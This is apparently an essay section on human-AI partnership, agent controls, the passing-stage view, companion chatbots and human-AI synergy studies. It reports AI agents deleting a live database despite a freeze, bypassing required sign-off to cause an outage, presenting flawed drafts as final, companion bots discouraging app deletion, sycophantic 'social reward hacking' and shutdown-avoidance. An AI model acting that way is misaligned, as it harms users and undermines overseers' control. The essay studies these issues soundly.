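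Shneiderman proposes giving users better controls by adding a panel to the chat box where they can choose a goal, style, tone and format, since most users don't know what options exist. Fischer, in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans*, distinguishes adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour, from adaptable ones, which users change. One employee in the study by Qadri and colleagues told the agent to reply less often. It agreed, but the employee had no idea where in its memory the change was stored. An adaptable agent would have had a setting the employee could inspect and change back. Fischer admits that powerful tools take effort to learn. Shneiderman's panel helps users state a request but gives them little control over what an agent does two hours later.

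### An agent with the user's accounts

A coding agent can change live software with its user's permissions, and a personal agent can send email or spend money. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, broadly defined to include chatbots. They found that what people could see, stop and undo depended on the system's setup as well as the underlying model. This supports Shneiderman's claim that control is a matter of design. Incident reports can't show how often agents fail, because most uneventful sessions never reach a public database.

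In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database. The founder had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent was still able to delete the data. Advocates of partnership would want an agent that reliably respects the freeze, while advocates of the tool view would want a lock that makes the deletion impossible, like the interlock on an aircraft's reverse thrust. A user can have both, but only the lock still protects the data when the agent misunderstands its instructions.

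Having the user approve every action would also keep the decision with them, but it takes time. If an agent takes 300 steps to fix a bug and each approval takes 20 seconds, the user spends 100 minutes on approvals and may start approving steps without reading them. Wang and colleagues therefore want controls between full delegation and doing everything by hand. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using agents, recommends letting users edit the plan before work starts and pause or stop it later. Some of its participants had used agents that failed to notice they were stuck or presented imperfect drafts as final.

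People who favor AI as a partner now ask for much the same. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) keeps the word "teammates" but argues that people should be able to inspect and interrupt the AI's work, and warns that a rushed checkpoint doesn't give them real control. On coding agents, the two sides disagree more about what to call the AI than about what controls people should have over it.

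Shneiderman's design principles include reversible actions, which are easy to provide for a photo. Whether an agent's work can be reversed depends on the action. A user can delete a draft email but can't make the recipient forget a sent one. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but they can recover a deleted database only if a usable copy exists. Qadri and colleagues found that even in ordinary office software, when their agent made a chain of edits in a shared document, people had no easy way to isolate and reverse them. Asking the user first is most worthwhile for actions that nobody can reverse.

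Shneiderman holds that people and organisations must answer for errors, never the machine, but this doesn't settle which person should answer. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, affecting customers who had never used the agent. The engineer, whoever assigned the task and whoever set the permissions could all have had some part in the outage.

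*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in smaller companies, assigns responsibility by role. An agent may prepare the check on an invoice, but the finance department is responsible for the payment. The paper also warns against using employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* adds that responsibility is fair only when it is matched by control. By that standard, an engineer who could not see or stop an agent's change is less responsible than whoever let the agent act with the access to make it and without a second sign-off.

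## The case that partnership is a passing stage

Advocates of AI as a partner and advocates of AI as a tool both want people involved in the work. On the passing-stage view, human involvement improves the result only until AI can do the job better alone. A hospital that accepted this view might build a good doctor-AI team now and dissolve it once the doctor no longer improved the results.

### Licklider's interim

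Licklider himself wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex systems, and that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of the tasks people then considered their own. The machines of 1960 gave only a hint of this. One program proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar errors. Licklider conceded the point partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence.

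Licklider cared more about the years of partnership than about what would follow them. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He supposed that symbiosis would take five years to develop, leaving 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". That range is too wide to test. But he expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history, so he thought partnership worth building even if it didn't last.

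### What happened in chess

Chess is the usual example, because its partnership stage may already have come and ended. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

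In 2005 a person could still make a chess computer stronger. An online "freestyle" tournament that year let people enter with any combination of players and computers. By Kasparov's account, a strong player with an ordinary laptop outmatched Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at getting their machines to examine positions deeply.

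It is much less clear when this stopped. Kevin Kelly, in *The Inevitable* (2016), reported that human-computer teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle championship and engines playing alone won 42. These totals mean little unless we know how many of each entered and whom they played. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, a leading engine, with 28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games. Engines were plainly improving fast, but no human-computer team took part in that match.

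Correspondence chess provides some evidence that people now add little to chess engines. Players have days for each move and may consult engines, and nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. If people could still add much, the best players should win more often. But chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough, so a small human contribution might not show up in the results.

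The person's contribution was therefore clear in 2005, doubtful by the late 2010s and hard to detect now. Nobody seems to have run the matches that would date the change, in which both sides use the same engine and hardware but only one includes a person. Counting from León, the interim in chess lasted perhaps 10 to 20 years, near the bottom of Licklider's range.

Chess also suits the passing-stage view unusually well because its rules fix the goal, which stays the same throughout the game. The holidaymaker's goal wasn't fixed in advance, and they only later realised that they wanted the sea.

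### Why a better AI leaves less to add

Suppose an AI reads scans and a doctor has the final say. The AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The doctor corrects a share $c$ of those errors, but also overturns a share $s$ of the AI's correct readings. The doctor improves on the AI alone only if

$$c \times e > s \times (1-e).$$

Suppose an AI reads 90 scans in 100 correctly and a doctor corrects half of its errors, or 5 readings. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone as long as the doctor overturns fewer than 5 of the 90 correct readings, or about one in 18. If the AI improves to 99 in 100, a doctor who still corrects half of its errors fixes only half a reading per 100 scans on average, and must overturn fewer than one correct reading in 198 for the pair to remain more accurate.

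The doctor reads scans as well as before, but the AI has improved, so the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more correct readings to spoil. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The doctor could still help by taking over only the kinds of scan that the AI reads badly, as long as there are any. A partner who once improved accuracy can therefore end up reducing it. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which suggests that this already happens.

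### What AI does alone in 2026

One measure of how close this is in other fields is the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

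A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. If a computer can easily check the answers, these failures matter little, because the model can try again. Otherwise, somebody has to find out which attempts failed.

The trend looks more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add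 the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so difficulty rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

Mathematics provides the most striking cases. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no known fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help, and that its central construction was unlike anything the field had used. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but apparently no person understood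 the proof at first. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by hand. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but having a person read the rest of a machine-checked proof doesn't make its correctness any more certain. For this kind of result, software now does the judging that Licklider's plan gave to people.

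### Where the work still passes through people

Most work doesn't come with a proof checker. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Google's model worked unsupervised for 11 hours to speed up a large program with nearly 17,000 automated tests. The engineers reviewed its proposals, shipped two and rejected four. The two changes they shipped cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions and made the program load 21% faster. Google was promoting a new model, so this is probably a favourable case. Even so, people wrote the instructions and rejected most of the proposals.

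Company-wide figures show a similar pattern. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. The 88% combines changes where a person had to repair the code with changes where a person decided what the code was for. On the passing-stage view, a better model may remove the need for repairs, but it may not remove the need for someone to decide the code's purpose.

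Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such internal records with estimates derived from METR's chart. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam blames benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. However, the ratios depend on converting a general capability index into task lengths. Critics have questioned that index and asked whether some of the companies' tasks were possible at all.

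Anthropic may be further along. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

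Research can also get faster while people remain part of it. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, in an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). But the article explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is closer to Licklider's partnership than to the end of it.

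In science more broadly, about 41% of scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck shifts to later ones, such as testing and checking. This keeps people busy for now, but it is a weak argument that they will always be needed. A cell culture takes days to grow whether a person or a robot looks after it, and in mathematics Lean already does much of the checking.

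### Reasons to keep people that don't rest on accuracy

A person may know something the system doesn't, as when a doctor remembers that a patient moved during the scan. That advantage lasts only until someone records the movement where the AI can use it, so it depends more on access to information than on the model's ability. No model could have looked up the holidaymaker's wish for the sea before the first draft prompted it, but a more capable system might draw it out with two good questions instead of a long joint session.

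People may also be needed to set goals, for either of two reasons. One is that they choose better than models do. That depends on present ability, and it has some support for now. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. The other reason is that people have to live with the outcome and so have a right to choose it. Better models don't weaken that claim, just as an architect's skill doesn't give them the right to decide whether a town should have a bridge.

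The two reasons are easy to confuse in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If it succeeds, people may stop doing much of the judging. Even then, OpenAI's conditions for deciding whether to proceed at all would still apply: it wants those decisions to depend on preserving human control and on democratic choice.

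Accountability also remains necessary however accurate the AI becomes, because an injured patient needs a person or an institution to answer for the mistake. But a hospital can be responsible for an AI that reads scans alone, as it is for an infusion pump, so this need doesn't require a doctor on every scan. Where a doctor and the AI together are less accurate than the AI alone, keeping the doctor just to sign leads to more wrong readings. Accountability is a better argument for giving a named person authority over whether and where the hospital uses the system than for assigning that person to every case.

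Oversight may even matter more as systems improve. An AI that is excellent at its task can still pursue the wrong aim, and a more capable one can do more damage before anyone stops it. To leave it unsupervised safely, people would need good evidence about its aims, which high accuracy doesn't provide. But overseers have to understand the work, and they may lose that understanding if they no longer do any of it.

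Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, question the idea that a single AI will replace the human partner. They expect general intelligence to emerge from societies of agents, in networks that also include people. But such a network could outperform any single model even if its human members contributed nothing to its intelligence. They argue more convincingly that people will have to govern these networks than that people will make them more intelligent.

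Some people will also want to understand the answer. The Unique Games proof settled whether the conjecture was true, but Moshkovitz still wanted to know why, and she suspected a more natural proof might exist. She used an AI model to work out the paper's claims.

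## The dispute over AI that adapts to needs and emotions

Moshkovitz went to an AI model for an explanation. Others go to one for company or encouragement, or to complain about their day. Some researchers and developers want AI to serve these needs well over months or years. Critics reply a machine that appears to care about its users misleads them.

### What adapting to a person can mean

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix a program and adds that their boss will fire them if it isn't working by tonight. A system that detects emotion recognizes the stress, and one that adjusts its tone drops the jokes and gets to the point. One that remembers earlier conversations might also recall that the same thing happened last month. Once the program works, the chatbot could ask whether the user wants to talk about the job, which would serve a need the user never stated. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell,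 Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses a similar case and suggests that Claude might notice the stress and "consider whether to address it".

Users have more control over some of this adaptation than the rest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a January 2026 update that made one ChatGPT model better at matching its tone to the context. Users could also choose a style and set how warm it should be. In Fischer's terms, these settings make the system adaptable, and the automatic changes in tone make it adaptive. Users can reverse a setting they chose but may never notice that the model has changed its tone.

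### Picard's case for emotional skill

In *Affective Computing* (1997), Rosalind Picard, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". She proposed that computers should recognise and express emotions and in some cases "have" them.

One of Picard's arguments was that AI would need something like emotions to make good decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient, "Elliot", who still scored normally or better on intelligence tests after a tumour damaged his frontal lobe. Asked to schedule an appointment, Elliot would consider one possible time after another without settling on any. He also kept repeating bad decisions. Damasio hypothesised that feelings normally steer people away from options with bad associations, which shortens the search. Picard thought the AI programs of the 1990s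 resembled Elliot. Current models do much better, though nobody designed emotions into them, so her argument looks weaker now, unless training has produced some equivalent.

Picard's argument about communication has held up better. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, at Stanford, repeated classic experiments on social behaviour with a computer in place of one of the people. In one, a computer gave people a short lesson and they then evaluated its performance. They rated it more favourably when that computer asked for the evaluation than when a different one did. The general pattern held even for computer science students, who knew that computers have no feelings. Picard concluded from this that people treat computers socially, but that the computers of 1997 couldn't respond socially and would, for example, keep scrolling text after the user had started snoring.

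Picard's main example was a piano tutor that monitors the pupil's playing, face and perhaps heart rate. It offers harder exercises if the pupil is interested, and slows down and gives encouragement if the pupil is frustrated and making many errors. A pupil who seems distressed but plays correctly is harder to interpret, because the music may be sad or a key may be sticking, so the tutor may have to ask. Picard added that the tutor should not "always just try to make the user happy". It reads the pupil's emotions to help with the pupil's own goal of learning the piano.

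Today's chat systems work mostly from text. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* distinguishes what people report about their feelings from what they express while doing something else. A chat model gets both, since a user may write "I'm exhausted" or just send shorter and angrier messages. A speech model that processes sound directly can also use pitch, pace and pauses. All of this is still guesswork, because someone speaking slowly and quietly may be sad, tired, or sitting next to a sleeping baby.

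### Why the user's preferences don't stay put

The piano pupil's goal stays much the same throughout the lessons, but Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a lasting relationship with an AI can change what the person wants from it. Work on alignment usually assumes that people's goals exist beforehand and stay fixed, so that a system can learn them and people can judge the result. In the assistance game described earlier, for example, the person knows $\theta$ and the robot cannot change it. Kirk and colleagues say that in a relationship, the AI may change both the person's goals and their judgement of whether it meets them.

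Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose a lonely user gets two kinds of company. Conversations with a chatbot go well and score 9 out of 10. Time with friends is scarce and scores 4. At first the user cares more about friends, giving them a weight of 0.7 and the chatbot 0.3, so overall satisfaction is

$$0.3 \times 9 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.5.$$

After six months of easy, flattering conversation, the user sees even less of the friends, and that score has fallen to 2. But the user has also come to care less about them, and the weights are now 0.8 for the chatbot and 0.2 for friends:

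$$0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 2 = 7.6.$$

A company that tracked satisfaction would record a success, but by the user's original weights, satisfaction has dropped to $0.3 \times 9 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.1$. Better measurement can't settle which figure to use, because the user's original preferences conflict with their current ones.

Kirk and colleagues call the harmful version of this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. A chatbot could similarly use social cues, earning high ratings through flattery or prolonging conversations through emotional appeals, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that chatbots from the companion company Replika discouraged users from deleting the app. They also note that people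 have grieved when companion services closed. Such attachment can make a system hard to shut down even if its outputs never discourage shutdown.

This can all happen without anyone intending it. Training a model to win users' approval can produce flattery as a by-product, and users may become attached without seeking it. Kirk and colleagues open with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without wanting or expecting to.

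They expect the influence to grow as AI becomes more personal and does more for its users. People feel they are in a relationship when each party's behaviour affects the other, when neither could easily be replaced, and when each meeting builds on the last. A chatbot that remembers a user's history and runs their calendar meets these conditions much better than one that forgets everything overnight. Whether the AI feels anything in return matters little to the argument, because the user's own perception changes their behaviour.

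The evidence is stronger for the separate steps than for the whole process. Studies of human relationships show that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, but a chatbot may not have the same effect as a friend. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, which can't show preferences changing over months. Researchers have begun to test parts of the argument in experiments with warm and relationship-seeking models.

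### Three needs and three dilemmas

If preferences can shift, a developer needs some other guide to what is good for the user. Kirk and colleagues take theirs from a psychological theory of three basic needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness.

Competence is the experience of mastering something. An AI that writes a student's essay helps today, but the student might be better off next year for having struggled with it. The dilemma is how far to favour a person's future interests over their present ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could sometimes deliberately make its help harder to get, so that people keep their abilities.

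Autonomy means making choices that are really one's own. An assistant that knows its user well can simplify a confusing set of options, but the same knowledge makes the user easier to steer. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of mind from undue influence.

Relatedness is the sense of belonging and connection with others. An AI companion may relieve loneliness, but someone who gets used to one that never argues may become worse at handling disagreement with people.

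Lena, an imaginary user, has moved to a new city for work and knows nobody there. In January she tells her chatbot that she wants to make friends by the summer. She talks to it for an hour most evenings. One Friday in March, colleagues invite her to dinner. She is nervous and tells the chatbot she would rather stay in and talk.

If the chatbot replies that a quiet evening sounds lovely, it gives Lena what she wants tonight but works against the goal she set in January. If it refuses to talk to make her go, it treats an adult like a child, and she may spend the evening alone anyway. It could instead remind her of her plan, ask what worries her about the dinner, help her think of things to talk about, and leave the decision to her. The chatbot would still be influencing her, but openly and toward a goal she chose herself.

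By June, Lena has stopped accepting invitations. She says she is happy, prefers the chatbot's company and no longer cares about making friends. Her January goal can't settle the matter now, because she is entitled to change her mind. But more than a hundred evenings with the chatbot could have influenced that change.

How she came to her new preference matters more than how satisfied she is. If the chatbot agreed with every excuse she made, the preference is partly its product. If it encouraged her to go out, and she found after five dinners that she liked quiet evenings better, the preference is more plausibly hers. Her circumstances also matter. Someone who works nights or looks after a sick parent may have few other chances of company, so the chatbot may not be displacing anyone. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI, as Kirk and colleagues note, so a lonely person who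 uses a chatbot heavily might have been just as lonely without it.

### The case for keeping a distance

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants developers to stop AI from seeming like a person at all. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) describes a system that imitates consciousness convincingly but has no experiences. He thought developers could build one within two or three years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, apparent desires and claims about its own feelings. He expects some people to become so convinced that these systems are conscious that they campaign for AI rights. He also fears that the illusion would make people more dependent on AI and weaken their ties to each other.

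Suleyman proposes AI that "doesn't claim to have experiences, feelings or emotions" and never tries to win sympathy by saying that it suffers. He would also build in moments that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits, and perhaps require them by law.

The case for distance doesn't depend on his prediction about AI rights. When a friend says "I was worried about you", much of the comfort comes from its being true. If a chatbot says the same thing without having worried, the user takes comfort in something false. Telling users they are talking to software may not prevent this. The computer science students knew what a computer was and still responded to it socially. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him work for months on ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

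Picard took people's social responses to computers as a reason to give computers emotional skills. The same evidence can support leaving social cues out, since people react to them regardless of what they know about the machine.

Suleyman himself doesn't go that far. He wants to build "the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable", and he thinks memory and personality are valuable if developers handle them carefully. In his view, a chatbot could tell Lena that moving to a new city is hard and ask about her week, but it shouldn't say that it missed her. People who want AI to serve emotional needs could accept this rule without giving up much, because the chatbot could still support Lena without falsely claiming to have missed her.

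Even with this rule, much of the worry about dependence remains. Lena might come to rely on a chatbot that never claims to have feelings, and that she doesn't think is conscious, just because it is always available, remembers everything and never shows impatience with her.

Suleyman also argues that seemingly conscious AI will appear only if someone engineers it. Kirk and colleagues point to social behaviour that training produces without anyone designing it, including sycophancy and attempts to avoid shutdown. The evidence supports them at least on sycophancy. A complete imitation of a conscious person may well take deliberate work, but a promise not to build one won't prevent these smaller effects, so developers have to test for them.

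### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic and Suleyman disagree about giving AI human-like traits. Askell and colleagues write that encouraging Claude to adopt some of these traits "may be actively desirable". They want Claude's help to come from care for the user. Suleyman would probably think the word "care" invites the illusion he wants to break.

Askell and colleagues accept the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. They consider flattery and fostering isolation corrosive, and paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

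This guidance works fairly well for Lena in March, when a trusted friend would probably bring up her plan. It helps less in June. By then she has reflected on her reliance on the chatbot and endorsed it, but months of talking to the chatbot may have shaped her reflection.

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version in October 2026, organised around five values that include human agency and care. OpenAI explains the first of the five, faithfulness to human intent, as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The current version also explains how the model should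 use memories and other context to work out what people want.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, which include Lena's situation in June.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written seven months before the update, OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Much depends on what counts as "non-beneficial". By Lena's own account, her hour each evening might count as beneficial in June but not in January.

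Under the same document, the model can pick up a preferred tone from context, but it should change its factual stance only if the user explicitly asks. By default, it should also avoid sycophancy, which means telling a user who likes a warm manner that their business plan has a flaw.

The two companies differ more on how far a model should judge what is good for people. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as the request. OpenAI's models follow a chain of command. The company worries that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Claude is therefore probably freer to mention Lena's January plan unprompted, although OpenAI's commitment to human agency could also support mentioning it.

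Companies that sell companionship have less reason to discourage attachment. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive on the appeal of something that is "always there for you, that never criticises you". They report that in 2023, users of Character AI, which hosts AI companions, spent about four times as long in a conversation as ChatGPT users.

Written aims also don't guarantee behaviour. On the day OpenAI announced the new Model Spec, it adjusted GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to free users, signed-out users and those on the cheaper Go plan, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. So at least one version had been flattering people too much, despite the earlier default against sycophancy.

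Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, a critique of Anthropic's approach, warns that long use can create a loop in which the AI keeps confirming a user's views and the flattery gradually changes the user. Checking replies one at a time could miss this, because each reply supporting Lena's decision to stay in may look kind and reasonable on its own. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* takes a step towards catching such problems by adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models.

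### Rules for companion chatbots

Developers have written stricter policies for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 the company clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for them. OpenAI sets these rules itself and can change them.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must have a protocol for dealing with talk of suicide. When they know that a user is a minor, at least every three hours they must remind the user to take a break and say that the chatbot isn't human.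 Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

China's internet regulator focused more on dependence in its draft measures for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Under the draft, providers could not make replacing social contact or creating dependence a design goal. They also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and step in when a user showed signs of addiction or extreme emotion.

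The Californian reminders deal mainly with the mistaken belief that Suleyman worries about. They would do little for Lena, who knows she is talking to software. The Chinese draft comes closer to addressing her problem, but a provider can detect emotional dependence only by monitoring its users' emotions, which means collecting more intimate information about the people it is supposed to protect.

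## Whether people and AI do better together than alone

What a chatbot does for Lena is hard to score because people disagree about what would count as doing well. A doctor and an AI reading scans together are easier to assess, because researchers can count the correct readings and compare that number with how many each gets right alone. Much of the argument between the partnership view and the passing-stage view depends on that comparison.

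### Two conditions for synergy

Suppose a doctor and an AI each read the same 100 scans and each get 80 right. If both misread the same 20, combining their readings can't help. If they misread different scans, more than 80 scans get at least one correct reading. That helps only if the correct reading is chosen when the two differ. The doctor could choose, or a formula could, for example by taking the more confident reading.

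*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied both conditions using photographs of 16 kinds of animals and objects, such as bears, boats and ovens, distorted to make them harder to recognise. Five image-recognition networks and 145 people classified the photographs, and the people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The people did not see the networks' answers. A statistical model combined the two sets of answers afterwards.

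People and networks tended to struggle with different pictures. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlation between two classifiers' judgements, where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect agreement. It was about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. A person and a network could therefore beat both two people and two networks, as long as their accuracy was fairly similar. Pairing a person with AlexNet, a weak network, did not always beat pairing two people.

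Confidence made it easier to choose between human and AI answers. On the most distorted pictures, combining the answers alone gave 63.6% correct. Adding both sides' confidence and a correction for their habitual mistakes raised this to 74.8%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) points out that confidence helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that more confident answers are right more often. If a doctor feels equally sure of right and wrong readings, a formula can't use that confidence to tell them apart.

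### Birds and fake hotel reviews

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, produced synergy on one task and a loss on another. Online workers identified birds, spotted fake hotel reviews or classified satellite images, 30 items each. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that exactly 22 of the 30 were right, but told participants the AI was 90% accurate.

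| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Illustrative ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The ceilings in the last column are illustrations, not results. They show how often at least one of the two would be right if their errors were independent:

$$\text{ceiling} = 1-(1-H)(1-A).$$

When identifying birds, the person is wrong 19% of the time and the AI 27%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in $0.19 \times 0.27$, or about 5%, of cases, and someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would be right in the other 95%. Real errors are seldom independent, since a blurred picture is hard for everyone, so the true maximum accuracy is lower. Discussion could raise it by producing a correct answer that neither started with.

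The same assumption lets us estimate roughly how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. On the reviews, exactly one of the two answers would be right about 48% of the time. Always siding with the AI in those cases would be right about seven times in ten, but to finish at 69% overall, participants must have chosen correctly only about six times in ten. In such cases on the birds, always siding with themselves would have been right about six times in ten, but participants chose correctly nearly nine times in ten.

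The participants whose scores appear in the "together" column also saw a warning note whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. The notes helped with two similar woodpeckers that the AI often confused. People could tell them apart reasonably well unaided. They did significantly worse when they saw only the AI's answer, but not when they also saw the note.

The notes helped less with the reviews than they should have. The AI was right on only one of the five reviews with more than three exclamation marks and two of the five with under 50 words, and the notes gave figures of this kind. Because a review is either real or fake, someone who knew nothing about hotels could have reversed the AI's answer on those ten reviews and got seven right. Accepting its answer on the other 20 would have added 19, for a total of 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants averaged 69%, and the notes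 didn't significantly improve their accuracy on the reviews that had them. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it.

These figures are rough because each condition had about 25 people. On the satellite images, people working alone got about 90% right, much better than the AI, and neither its answers nor the notes significantly changed their overall score. So people who are better than the AI at a task won't necessarily gain from its help.

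### What 106 experiments found

The bird and review examples fit a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A $g$ of 0.5 means an advantage of half a standard deviation.

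| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all results | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy on tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy on tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

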